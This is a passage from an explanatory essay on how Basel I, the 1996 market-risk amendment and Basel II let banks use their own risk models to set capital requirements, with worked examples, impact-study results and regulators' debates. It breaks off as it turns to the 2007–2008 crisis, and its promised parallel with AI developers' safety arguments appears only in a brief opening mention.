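# Banks' own risk models under Basel II, the tightening of capital rules after 2008, and the parallel with AI developers' safety arguments

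## Bank capital rules and the first use of banks' own models, 1988–1998

Since the late 1990s, bank regulators have let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank therefore supplies the risk estimate that sets its own requirement, and a lower estimate saves it money. People who work on AI rules look to this case because the companies that build the most capable AI models also write the safety arguments for their own products, and because the banking arrangement has almost thirty years of history, including a severe financial crisis.

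### Capital and risk weights

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and creditors do. A bank with $1,000 million of assets might fund them with $950 million of deposits and other debt and $50 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $30 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If the loss is $60 million, the capital is gone and the depositors and creditors are $10 million short. But banks have a reason to hold as little capital as they can, because it usually costs them more than deposits do, as Cornford explains in *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril* (2008).

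The simplest capital rule requires banks to hold capital equal to a fixed share of their total assets. American regulators had such a rule in the early 1980s. Its weakness is that a bank must hold as much capital against a government bond as against a loan of the same size to a property developer, although the loan earns more. Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta (2018), in *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*, report that American banks' holdings of safe, liquid assets shrank in those years and that regulators came to suspect that the rule was partly responsible.

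Risk weights deal with this. A risk weight is a percentage by which the regulator multiplies an asset's value to reflect its risk, and the sum of all the multiplied values is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The required capital is then a percentage of that sum. Here is the same bank under the weights that most countries adopted after 1988:

| Asset | Value ($m) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value ($m) |
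|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bonds of its own government | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 100% | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 520 |

At a minimum of 8%, the bank needs 0.08 × $520 million = $41.6 million in capital. It has $50 million, so its ratio is 50 ÷ 520, or 9.6%, and it passes. If the weight on company loans falls from 100% to 70%, risk-weighted assets fall to $430 million, the requirement falls to $34.4 million, and the ratio rises to 11.6%, even though the loans are the same and the shareholders have added no capital. Whoever sets the weights therefore affects a bank's reported strength as much as its shareholders do.

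### Basel I

The weights in the table come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014) traces the Committee's origin to the 1974 failures of two banks, Herstatt in Germany and Franklin National in New York. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Committee in response. The Committee agrees on standards but cannot make law, so each country writes the standards into its own rules.

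By the early 1980s the Committee's main worry was that banks had too little capital. In the United States, equity had fallen from about 8% of total assets in 1960 to below 6% by 1975. Banks in countries with lax rules could also undercut their foreign competitors, and American and European bankers complained about Japanese banks in particular.

The result was the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I. It set the 8% minimum, which international banks had to reach by the end of 1992, and required at least half of that capital to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. It used only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Loans to all private companies carried 100%. Home mortgages carried 50%, on the ground that they had a record of very low losses in most countries. Promises to lend also counted. Before weighting,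 a credit line with an original term of more than a year counted at half its value, and one of a year or less at zero.

The Basel Committee said that its risk weights involved broad-brush judgements, that banks should not use them to price loans, and that a capital ratio judged in isolation could mislead. Even so, Basel I spread far beyond the international banks it was written for. *Bank capital standards*, Jackson's article on the proposed successor to Basel I, reports that more than 100 countries had by then adopted the original rules. Hinterschweiger and colleagues point out that most internationally active banks were still using Basel I weights to calculate their capital ratios during the 2007–2008 crisis.

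### Two complaints about flat weights

The first complaint was that Basel I required the same capital for all loans with the same risk weight, even when some were riskier than others. Suppose a $100 loan to a sound company leaves the bank $0.40 a year after funding costs, running costs and expected losses, while the same loan to a shaky company leaves $1.20. Basel I requires $8 of capital against either loan. The sound loan earns 5% on that capital and the shaky one 15%, so a bank short of capital has a strong incentive to prefer the shaky borrower.

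The single weight could differ widely from banks' own view of risk. In the speech *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* (1998), Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that large banks' internal capital allocations for individual company loans ranged from less than 1% to well over 30%, whereas the rules required a flat 8%. Bankers call this internal figure economic capital, the amount a bank thinks it needs to keep its chance of insolvency below a target.

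The second complaint was about securitisation, in which a bank pools loans and sells investors claims on the payments. Once the loans leave the balance sheet, the bank no longer has to hold capital against them. Greenspan called securitisation the main tool for regulatory capital arbitrage, meaning transactions that lower the capital requirement by exploiting the gap between the rule and the risk. Securitisation can cut required capital much more than it cuts risk. Suppose a bank has $100 of company loans and estimates that the safer half needs 2% capital and the riskier half 14%. That comes to $1 plus $7, the same $8 that Basel I requires. If the bank then securitises the safer half, its capital ratio looks the same or better, because the requirement drops to $4, but its own estimate of the capital it needs drops only to $7.

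Cornford puts the non-mortgage securitisations of the ten largest American banks at more than 25% of their loans in March 1998, and those of European banks at $41 billion in 1997, up from $8.5 billion two years earlier. Arbitrage accounted for only part of this, since banks also securitise to raise funds and earn fees. But according to Cornford, a Basel Committee working group's paper, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), attributed a major part of the growth in non-mortgage deals to arbitrage.

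Greenspan saw arbitrage as a safety valve. If a rule required 8% capital against a loan that warranted only 1%, he argued, a bank that could not get round the rule would have to give up a safe line of business. He worried more about the riskier assets that banks kept on their books. A bank whose own analysis called for 15% capital could hold 12% and still count as well capitalised. Both points led him towards bringing the regulatory requirement closer to the banks' own figures.

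### The 1996 amendment

Regulators had by then let banks use their own models for market risk, the risk of losing money when the prices of bonds, shares, currencies or commodities move. Basel I covered mainly credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay, and had no general charge for market risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised approach, in which the regulator would set the charges. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the Committee agreed. *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the final terms, which member countries had to apply by the end of 1997. A bank could choose the standardised approach or, with its supervisor's approval, an internal model.

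The model's job is to produce a value at risk (VaR) every day. This is the loss that the bank's trading positions should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The Committee fixed the probability at 1% and the period at ten trading days, and required at least one year of past price data. A bank could estimate the loss for one day and scale it up, usually by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The capital charge was then the higher of two numbers:

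capital charge = the larger of (yesterday's VaR) and (*m* × average daily VaR over the last 60 trading days), where *m* is at least 3

If the bank in the table has a trading desk with a steady one-day VaR of $0.4 million, its ten-day VaR is about $1.26 million, and the capital charge is three times that, or $3.8 million. To fit this charge into the 8% ratio, the bank multiplies it by 12.5 (1 ÷ 0.08) and adds the result, $47.4 million, to its risk-weighted assets.

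Banks disliked the multiplier of three. Some said their models were precise enough not to need it, and others said it would remove the incentive to build a model. The Basel Committee replied that price movements have "fat tails", meaning extreme days are more common than the usual bell curve predicts, and that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models also missed trading within the day and exceptional events, and many used crude shortcuts to value options. The factor of three was a judgement about how much these problems might add up to. It guards against errors that every bank's model shares, but does much less about differences between banks, because it multiplies whatever the model produces. If a model misses a quarter of the risk, the charge is still a quarter too low.

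Catching such a model was the task of backtesting, the comparison of a model's forecasts with what then happened. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with its one-day VaR for that day. (Over ten days the positions would change too much for a fair comparison.) A day on which the loss is larger than the VaR is an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days, and the number of exceptions decides the multiplier:

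| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the multiplier went up unless the bank could show that its model was sound and that it had, for instance, just had bad luck. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, and the supervisor was to make the bank start repairing the model at once. For the worst failures, the supervisor could withdraw permission to use the model.

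The Committee openly acknowledged that the test was weak. An accurate model will, by chance, produce five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years, which puts it in the yellow or red zone. The opposite error, passing an inaccurate model, is more worrying. A model whose VaR covers only 98% of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years. A model with 97% coverage still does so in 12.8% of years, although its VaR would have to rise by nearly a quarter to meet the standard if returns follow a bell curve.

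The penalty was also capped. Raising the multiplier from three to four increased the charge by a third, enough to offset a VaR understated by up to 25%. A bank whose model understated its VaR by 40% would, even in the red zone, have a charge of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times its true VaR, compared with 3 times for a bank with an accurate model. For understatements above 25%, the rules relied on the supervisor to intervene.

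The Committee did not trust the models on their own for one category, specific risk, which is the risk that a particular share or bond falls for reasons to do with its issuer. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this risk for debt securities, so the 1996 amendment required the modelled charge to be at least 50% of the standardised one. This was an early version of the output floor, the limit on models that the Committee would agree for banks' total risk-weighted assets in 2017. The Committee removed the 50% floor in September 1997, before the deadline for applying the amendment, as the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* entry explains.

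### Why regulators trusted the models

The best summary of the official reasoning comes from a conference that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held in February 1998 with the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve Board. In his welcome, Chester Feldberg said there were more than 250 participants, fifteen of them from the Basel Committee. William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, wrote in *Conference Overview* (1998) that the most significant theme was that "one-size-fits-all" capital rules would fail in the long run.

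Part of the case was that supervisors could not keep up with banks' business, which was becoming so sophisticated that precise rules for it were ever harder to write. McDonough gave more weight to the argument that each bank reacts to rules according to its own circumstances, so a single formula can have quite different effects at different banks, few of them intended. Participants concluded that supervision would come to rely less on specific rules and more on general principles of prudent management. Banks were already spending heavily to measure their risks for the sake of their own survival, and supervisors could build on that motive instead of working against it.

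At a 1996 panel discussion recorded in *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models* (Hellwig and Staub, 1996), Charles Freeland of the Bank for International Settlements said that the Committee let banks use their own models and in return insisted on higher standards of control. For example, a bank had to have a risk unit independent of its traders and had to use the same model in its daily management. Freeland thought these conditions considerably more important than the statistical ones.

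Martin Hellwig, the economist who chaired the panel, immediately saw that a bank might now design its model, at least partly, to reduce its capital requirement. Until then a bank had built its model only to understand its own risks, but now the model also determined how much capital it had to hold. The bank might even keep one model for itself and another for the regulator. Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation answered that the rules forbade a second model, since the approved one had to be tied into the bank's trading limits. That rule addresses the use of two models, but a bank could still favour the lower number each time a modelling choice is open, and Hellwig noted that the amendment set no standard for a good model.

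Hellwig also doubted that supervisors could hire people to match the experts at the big banks. Daniel Zuberbühler, who was responsible for such hiring at the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, agreed. He said experienced risk managers were expensive, and any he did recruit would soon leave for a bank or a consultancy. Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank thought the worry was overdone, since nobody minds if a football referee plays worse than the players. The comparison is fair when supervisors can see that a rule has been broken, but they often can't with a backtest that passes a model with only 98% coverage almost half the time.

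None of the critics wanted to return to fixed weights, though. Hellwig pointed to evidence that the 1988 weights had led banks to shift from ordinary loans into mortgages that were riskier than their 50% weight implied, and he saw no reasonable alternative to using models. One rival idea was precommitment, under which a bank would name its own maximum trading loss and pay a penalty if it lost more. Greenspan thought it promising for strong banks' trading books, but most of the panel disagreed, because in a falling market every bank near its limit would sell at the same time, and because a fine would further reduce the capital of a bank that had just taken losses.

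The banks wanted to extend models to credit risk, which made up much more of their business than market risk did. Zuberbühler put market risk at only about a tenth of a big Swiss bank's total capital requirement. According to Cornford, the banks expected the change to match capital more closely to risk and to lower their overall requirement. Even supporters of models were cautious. A trading model can be tested against 250 new days of market data every year, whereas defaults are rare and each bank has its own loan records. McDonough listed the shortage of historical data on defaults, the difficulty of comparing one bank's model with another's, and the lack of ways to validate them. Greenspan thought that a full internal-models approach for the whole bank could take a great deal of time and effort. Hellwig had closed the 1996 panel by guessing that there might well be another in ten years,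 on in-house models of credit risk. The definitive text of Basel II, which puts banks' own credit estimates into a formula written by the regulator, came out in mid-2006.

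## How Basel II turned a bank's own estimates into its capital requirement, 1999–2006

The Basel Committee published its first proposal for a new accord in June 1999, revised it in January 2001 and April 2003, and agreed on a text in June 2004. Banks had wanted their own models to determine the capital they held against credit risk, as they did for market risk. Under Basel II, a bank could estimate how likely its borrowers were to default and, if its systems were good enough, how much it would lose when they did, but the Committee wrote the formula that turned those estimates into a capital requirement. The Committee placed this arrangement between purely regulatory measures of risk and full internal models. It left open a further step towards full models if it could resolve its concerns about their reliability and comparability.

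Basel II kept Basel I's requirement that banks hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, and it hardly changed the definition of capital. The new formula was part of Pillar 1, the minimum requirement. Under Pillar 2, supervisors reviewed each bank and could demand more capital against risks that the formula missed. Pillar 3 set disclosure rules.

### Who supplies which number

Four numbers describe a loan in the new system. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year, and the loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if that happens. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower will owe at that moment, including any credit line it has yet to draw. Maturity (M) is, roughly, the number of years left until repayment. Basel II offered three approaches to credit risk, and they differ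 in who supplies these numbers for a loan to a company:

| | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB approach | Advanced IRB approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Not used | Bank | Bank |
| LGD | Not used | Regulator: 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan, 75% for a subordinated one | Bank |
| EAD | Regulator's rules | Regulator's rules | Bank |
| Maturity | Mostly not used | Regulator: normally 2.5 years | Bank, using the regulator's definition |
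| Risk weight | Regulator's table | Regulator's formula | Regulator's formula |

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates an average PD for each grade. Retail lending, which includes home mortgages and credit cards, had no foundation version, so any bank using IRB for these loans had to supply its own PD, LGD and EAD.

The standardised approach kept the fixed weights of Basel I but made them depend on borrowers' ratings from agencies such as Standard & Poor's. A loan to a company with one of the best ratings carried a weight of 20%, one to a company with a very poor rating 150%, and one to an unrated company 100%, as before. *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, lists the old and new weights. The weight on home mortgages fell from 50% to 35% and on other consumer loans from 100% to 75%,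 so part of Basel II's reduction in the capital requirement for household lending did not come from banks' models.

### The formula

The IRB formula is based on a simple model of default that Robert Merton published in 1974. In the model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts at the end of the year. The value of those assets depends partly on the economy and partly on factors specific to the company. Oldrich Vasicek later extended the model from one borrower to a whole loan book. When a book contains a very large number of small loans, the company-specific factors cancel out, and only the economy, which affects all the borrowers, can cause a very bad year. The regulator then has to decide how bad a year the bank should be able to survive and calculate what share of its borrowers would default in that year.

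For a company loan that is not in default, the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is:

K = (D × LGD − PD × LGD) × A

D = N( [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R) )

A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × w, where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))^2

risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a variable following the standard bell curve is at or below a given value, and G is the inverse of N. As in the 1996 amendment, multiplying by 12.5 converts a capital amount into risk-weighted assets.

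The line for D calculates the share of borrowers with a given PD that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. G(PD) turns the bank's estimate into a threshold. For a PD of 1%, the borrower defaults if its assets do worse than 2.33 standard deviations below average. G(0.999), which is 3.09, represents the state of the economy in the bad year, and R, the correlation, measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. Multiplying D by LGD gives the bank's loss in that year. Subtracting PD × LGD removes the loss the bank should expect in an average year, which it is supposed to cover from its interest income and reserves.

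The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives a practical reason for having only one shared factor. The Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone, not on the bank's other holdings, because it thought anything more elaborate would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. Essentially only one-factor models have that property. The formula therefore does not account for concentration. A bank that lends to property developers in a single city needs no more capital for a given loan than one that lends across many industries and continents. The Committee set the formula's parameters for well-diversified banks and left concentration at other banks to be addressed under Pillar 2.

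The formula set capital at a level that a bank's losses should exceed once in a thousand years. The Committee conceded that this might seem rather strict and gave two reasons for it. Some of what counted as capital, such as subordinated debt, absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money, and the banks' estimates would inevitably contain errors. The 99.9% level was thus partly a safety margin for those errors, much like the multiplier of three in the 1996 amendment.

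Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for a large book of one-year loans whose true PD is 1%. Under the formula's assumptions, losses would then exceed the bank's reserves and capital about once in 250 years instead of once in a thousand. The 250-year figure assumes that everything else in the model is right, including the correlation and the bell curve.

The correlation falls from 24% for the safest companies towards 12% for the weakest, on the view that a weak company is more likely to fail for reasons specific to it. The Committee derived these limits from default records held by supervisors in the Group of Ten countries. It also lowered the correlation by up to four percentage points for companies with annual sales below €50 million, although it admitted that the evidence on company size was inconclusive. At a PD of 1%, this reduction cuts the risk weight for the smallest companies from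 92% to 72%.

The Committee set the correlation for retail loans at 15% for home mortgages, 4% for credit cards and between 3% and 16% for most others. It based these figures partly on supervisors' loss records and partly on large banks' own models, looking for correlations that would make the formula give about the same capital for such loans as those models did. So the banks' models also influenced the part of the calculation that the regulator controlled.

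The last factor, A, adjusts for maturity, because a longer loan gives the borrower's credit quality more time to decline. With a PD of 1%, A is 1 for a one-year loan, 1.26 for 2.5 years and 1.69 for five years. It is larger for safer borrowers, because their credit quality has more room to decline. Retail loans have no separate maturity adjustment.

The formula adjusts the PD to reflect a very bad year but uses the LGD as the bank reports it, even though banks recover less in a recession, when collateral loses value. The Committee considered a second function to stress the LGD but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much for a single function to be appropriate. Instead, it told banks on the advanced approach to report LGDs that already reflected a downturn.

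### One loan, two estimates

For example, a €100 million loan to a large company might have a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The bank's credit analysts could defend a probability of default of either 1% or 0.5%.

| | PD 1% | PD 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (default rate × 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
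| Less expected loss (PD × 45%) | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the loan | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

The risk weights match those in the illustrative table the Basel Committee attached to the accord. Halving the PD cuts the capital by about a quarter, or €1.8 million. The cut is less than half mainly because the default rate in the bad year falls by less than the PD does, and because a lower PD raises both the correlation and the maturity factor. The Committee multiplied all IRB risk-weighted assets for credit risk by a scaling factor of 1.06, which raises the two requirements to €7.83 million and €5.90 million. Basel I required €8 million at either PD.

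Under the foundation approach, PD is the only number the bank supplies for this loan. Under the advanced approach, it also supplies the LGD, and the capital requirement is proportional to that figure. If the bank estimates the LGD at 30% instead of 45%, the requirement at a PD of 0.5% drops to €3.7 million before scaling, half of the original €7.39 million.

A bank gains proportionally more from halving its PD estimate when the borrower is safer. Cutting the PD from 2% to 1% lowers the risk weight by a fifth, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers it by a third. The PD is also hardest to check for the safest borrowers. A bank with 1,000 companies whose true PD is 0.1% should see about five defaults in five years. Even if defaults are independent, there is about a one-in-eight chance that it will see two or fewer, and its records will then seem to support a PD of 0.05% or less. The Committee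 did set a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies and banks, which corresponds to a risk weight of about 14%.

*The Sub-prime Crisis* says that the advanced approach "comes close to letting banks set their own Pillar 1 capital", with supervisors overseeing them. That is close to accurate, so much depends on how well supervisors check the banks' estimates. The same description would be too strong for the foundation approach, where the regulator fixes every input but one.

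### What a bank had to show

A bank could use the IRB approach only with its supervisor's explicit approval. It needed at least five years of data to estimate PDs, though during a three-year transition the supervisor could accept two years at first, then one more each year. It also had to show that, for at least three years, it had been using a rating system that broadly met the requirements. The 2004 text set further requirements for documentation, staff overrides of the model's ratings, stress tests, a credit risk control function and audit. A separate section covered validation, in which the bank checks its estimates, above all against the defaults and losses that later occur.

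The bank also had to use its estimates in its own business, a requirement the Basel Committee now calls the use test. The reasoning is the same as for the 1996 rule that a trading model must be part of daily management. If a bank approves and prices loans with the same PDs that it reports, it will lose money when an estimate is too low. This protects better against deliberate manipulation than against optimism. A low PD makes a loan look profitable and also reduces the capital required for it, so a lending department keen to grow may have no reason to question the estimate.

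Other conditions were meant to stop banks from picking whichever approach required less capital for each type of loan. A bank that adopted the IRB approach for part of its business had to agree a plan with its supervisor to extend it across the whole group, apart from minor portfolios. It could return to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of a large part of its lending business.

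Nineteen large American banking groups expected to spend an average of $42 million each on preparing for the advanced approaches, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator. The ten groups that broke down their figures would have spent nearly half of the money anyway to improve their risk management. A lower capital requirement was an obvious way for a bank to earn back what it had spent.

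The supervisor's task was at least as hard. The Basel Committee said it did not mean to dictate the details of how banks managed risk, and it left each country's supervisor to develop its own procedures for reviewing models. Two supervisors could therefore apply the same text and accept quite different estimates for similar loans.

Basel II also introduced a charge for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as a fraud or a lawsuit. The simplest method required capital equal to 15% of a bank's average gross income over three years. A second method applied 12, 15 or 18% to the gross income of each of eight lines of business. The third, the advanced measurement approaches, accepted the result of the bank's own model, and the regulator prescribed no formula. When the Committee collected data from 56 large banks outside the United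 States in late 2005, only 22 could produce a usable estimate from their own models.

### Two aims for the total

The Committee wanted to "broadly maintain the aggregate level" of minimum capital requirements while giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches. It used a scaling factor to reconcile these aims. It set the factor at 1.06 based on an earlier impact study, mainly to make up for its late decision to take expected losses out of the formula, and promised to raise or lower it if new data showed that total capital would change.

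The two aims were hard to meet together. If most large banks moved to an approach that required less capital than the standardised one, total capital could stay the same only if the standardised approach required clearly more than Basel I had. The new charge for operational risk might have raised the standardised requirement that far, but lower risk weights for mortgages and other household loans pushed it down. Banks calculated their requirements under both the old and the new rules in quantitative impact studies (QIS) to find out whether the total would stay the same.

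### The American study

The fourth study, QIS-4, caused the trouble. Four American agencies ran it from October 2004: the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Twenty-six banking groups took part, using only the advanced approaches. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), their combined minimum requirement would fall by 15.5% compared with the existing rules. The median fall was 26%, so the groups with the largest requirements would generally have smaller reductions. For Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, the median fall was 31%.

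| Type of exposure | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | −74.3% |
| Other home mortgages | −61.4% |
| Income-producing property | −41.4% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | −26.6% |
| Larger companies, banks and governments | −21.9% |
| Credit cards | +66.0% |
| Total, including the new operational risk charge | −12.5% |
| Total after allowing for loan-loss reserves | −15.5% |

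QIS-4 left out the 1.06 scaling factor. A rough calculation suggests that, with it included, required capital would still have fallen by 10 or 11% overall.

The differences between banks were at least as worrying as the average. The agencies asked some participants for their estimates on large corporate loans that several banks held jointly. Compared with one bank used as a benchmark, the others' capital requirements ranged from 30% lower to 190% higher, and certain banks were consistently low. For mortgages with identical features, the reported risk weights ran from 5% to 80%, so the capital required for a $200,000 mortgage could be anywhere from $800 to $12,800.

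The banking agencies all told a congressional hearing that the QIS 4 results varied too widely and needed more analysis, as *QIS 4 results are worrisome, say banking agencies* reported. In April 2005 they postponed the rule they had planned to publish that summer, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

The agencies' further analysis was somewhat reassuring. The banks had done the study on a best-efforts basis, with unfinished systems and no supervisor checking the figures. The economy was also strong in 2004, and a risk-sensitive formula should give lower capital requirements in good times. The previous study, from 2002, when the economy was weaker, had shown a fall of only 6% for American banks, though under somewhat different rules. The agencies estimated that the requirement for some portfolios could rise or fall by 20% or more over an economic cycle.

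Other findings suggested that the requirements were too low. Only a handful of banks had adjusted their LGDs for a downturn, as the rules required, and many had short data series that missed the bad years. But few banks had counted all the collateral and guarantees they were entitled to, and some had chosen cautious estimates where they lacked data, both of which raised their requirements. The agencies could not tell which effect was larger. They were more confident that the differences between banks came more from data and methods than from the loans themselves. Some of those methods differed in ways that Basel II allowed, so better systems alone would not have removed all the differences.

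### The FDIC and the leverage ratio

The FDIC was more critical. In *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, its chairman, Donald Powell (2005), told a Senate committee that much of the fall in capital requirements was built into the formula and that better data would not remove it. FDIC staff found that the 26 groups had predicted losses of 1.28% of loans for the coming year, whereas their actual losses were 0.69% in 2004 and averaged 0.93% over the twenty years from 1985. The FDIC reasoned that if the banks were already overstating their losses, Basel II in operation would produce even lower requirements than QIS-4 had.

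The comparison is evidence against the claim that bad data alone explained the fall. It is weaker as a forecast, because future losses could be worse than past ones and because the predictions are meant to include some costs that accounting losses leave out. Still, it gives little reason to expect that requirements would rise again once banks had better systems.

Powell mainly wanted to keep the American leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without adjusting for risk. Under US law, a bank with Tier 1 capital below 4% of its assets counted as undercapitalised and faced restrictions, and at 5% it could count as well capitalised. The risk-based test for a well-capitalised bank required Tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with exactly that amount has a leverage ratio of 6% times its average risk weight, so it needs an average risk weight of at least 67% to reach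 4%. Basel II would push the average risk weight below that level at many banks.

The FDIC did this calculation for the insured banks in each of the 26 groups. If they held only the capital that the existing risk-based rules required of a well-capitalised bank, 23 groups would still meet the 4% leverage standard. Under Basel II only nine would, and three of the other 17 would have less than 2% and count as critically undercapitalised. The calculation measured what the rule would permit. None of the groups planned to run its capital down that far, and healthy banks usually hold well over the minimum.

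Powell argued for keeping a capital rule that did not adjust for risk. Basel II, he said, relied on subjective inputs and left out some risks, such as a sudden shortage of cash or the effect of interest rates on loans that a bank holds to maturity. He added that no model could predict "the 100 year flood" in a bank's losses with any confidence. He also warned that market pressure might not stop large banks from operating with very little capital, because insured depositors have little reason to watch it, and that this would put the insurance fund at risk.

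A leverage ratio gives banks an incentive to choose the riskier asset, which is why regulators adopted risk weights in the 1980s. If it became the binding rule for most large banks, as the FDIC expected, that incentive would return, and the costly new models would make little difference to the capital requirement. The FDIC itself wrote in an appendix that a 5% leverage ratio essentially made Basel II inoperative. Powell's answer was to raise the Basel II requirements until they exceeded the leverage ratio for most banks in most circumstances, and to keep the leverage ratio as a backstop. The Basel text allowed countries to keep such a measure but did not require it.

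Smaller American banks objected that they would stay on the old rules, with capital of 4% against an ordinary mortgage, while QIS-4 implied about 1.5% for their largest competitors. Regulators responded with a separate proposal to modify Basel I for the banks that would keep using it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Basel Accords*. Powell also warned that the gap in capital requirements might send the safest mortgages to the big banks and the riskier ones to the banks whose rules hardly distinguished between them.

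### The decision to keep 1.06

The other countries went ahead. The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) covers 31 countries and includes some of the American data from QIS-4. For large international banks in the Group of Ten countries, the minimum requirement would fall by 6.8% on average under the approach each bank was most likely to use, including the 1.06 factor. It would fall by 7.1% under the advanced approach and 1.3% under the foundation approach, but rise by 1.7% under the standardised approach. For smaller banks, it would fall by 11.3% on average.

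Large banks had an incentive to adopt models. Those that calculated their requirement in two ways needed 13.3% less capital under the foundation approach than under the standardised one, and 5.1% less under the advanced approach than under the foundation one. None of the 82 large banks in the Group of Ten countries expected to use the standardised approach, and 72% expected to use the advanced one. Basel II was meant to leave total capital unchanged, but the large banks' total would have fallen. By a rough calculation, the scaling factor would have had to rise to at least 1.14 to restore it.

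The Basel Committee met in Berlin in May 2006 and kept the scaling factor at 1.06 (Basel Committee, 2006). It argued that good economic conditions had lowered the QIS5 results by an amount nobody could measure, and that the data were still uncertain. It expected supervisors to make sure that banks kept enough capital throughout the cycle. *QIS5 results show US right to worry* reported that one American regulator saw the new figures as proof that caution had been right, while Committee members insisted that they would not adjust anything.

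The Committee's argument has some merit, because a formula that gives the same total capital over a whole cycle must give less than the average in a boom. But the same uncertainty could have justified a temporarily higher factor. By leaving the factor unchanged, the Committee accepted a lower initial minimum and relied on supervisors to make up any shortfall.

### The transitional floors

As a further safeguard, the Committee limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall below the Basel I requirement during the first three years. Banks could start using the foundation approach at the end of 2006, with a floor of 95% of the Basel I requirement in the first year. The advanced approaches became available at the end of 2007, when the floor for all IRB banks was to be 90%. The floor was to drop to 80% at the end of 2008. A bank whose new requirement was below the floor had to add 12.5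 times the shortfall to its risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank needs $41.6 million of capital under Basel I and its IRB calculation gives $30 million. The floor holds its requirement at $39.5 million in the first year, $37.4 million in the second and $33.3 million in the third. After that nothing in the formula would keep it above $30 million, unless the supervisor stepped in. The Committee said it was prepared to keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged, but it also expected them to become impractical, because every bank would have to go on calculating its requirement under a rulebook that it had otherwise abandoned. (The output floor of 2017 avoids this by taking the current standardised approaches as its base.)

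In September 2005 the American agencies announced stricter terms: a later start and floors of 95%, 90% and 85% over at least three years. Banks would need their main regulator's approval to be released from the floors. The agencies also kept the leverage ratio. The final American rule of 2007 made the advanced approaches compulsory for groups with at least $250 billion of banking assets or $10 billion of foreign exposures, and optional for others. Banks using these approaches were to calculate their capital under both sets of rules during 2008 while the old rules stayed in force, so Basel II could not lower any American bank's requirement before 2009.

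## What banks' models had changed by the time of the 2007–2008 crisis

Banks went into the 2007–2008 crisis with too little capital, but the dates rule out most of the explanation that Basel II caused this by letting them use their own models to lower their capital requirements. In August 2007, losses on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, began to cut banks off from the markets where they borrow. Critics soon blamed the new capital rules. Vallascas and Hagendorff (2013), in *The Risk Sensitivity of Capital Requirements*, cite a Financial Times headline from February 2008, "Turmoil reveals the inadequacy of Basel II".

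### Which rules applied when

The table shows the credit risk rules at the last year-end before the crisis, in the month it began, and in the month the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The 1996 rules for trading books applied alongside Basel I.

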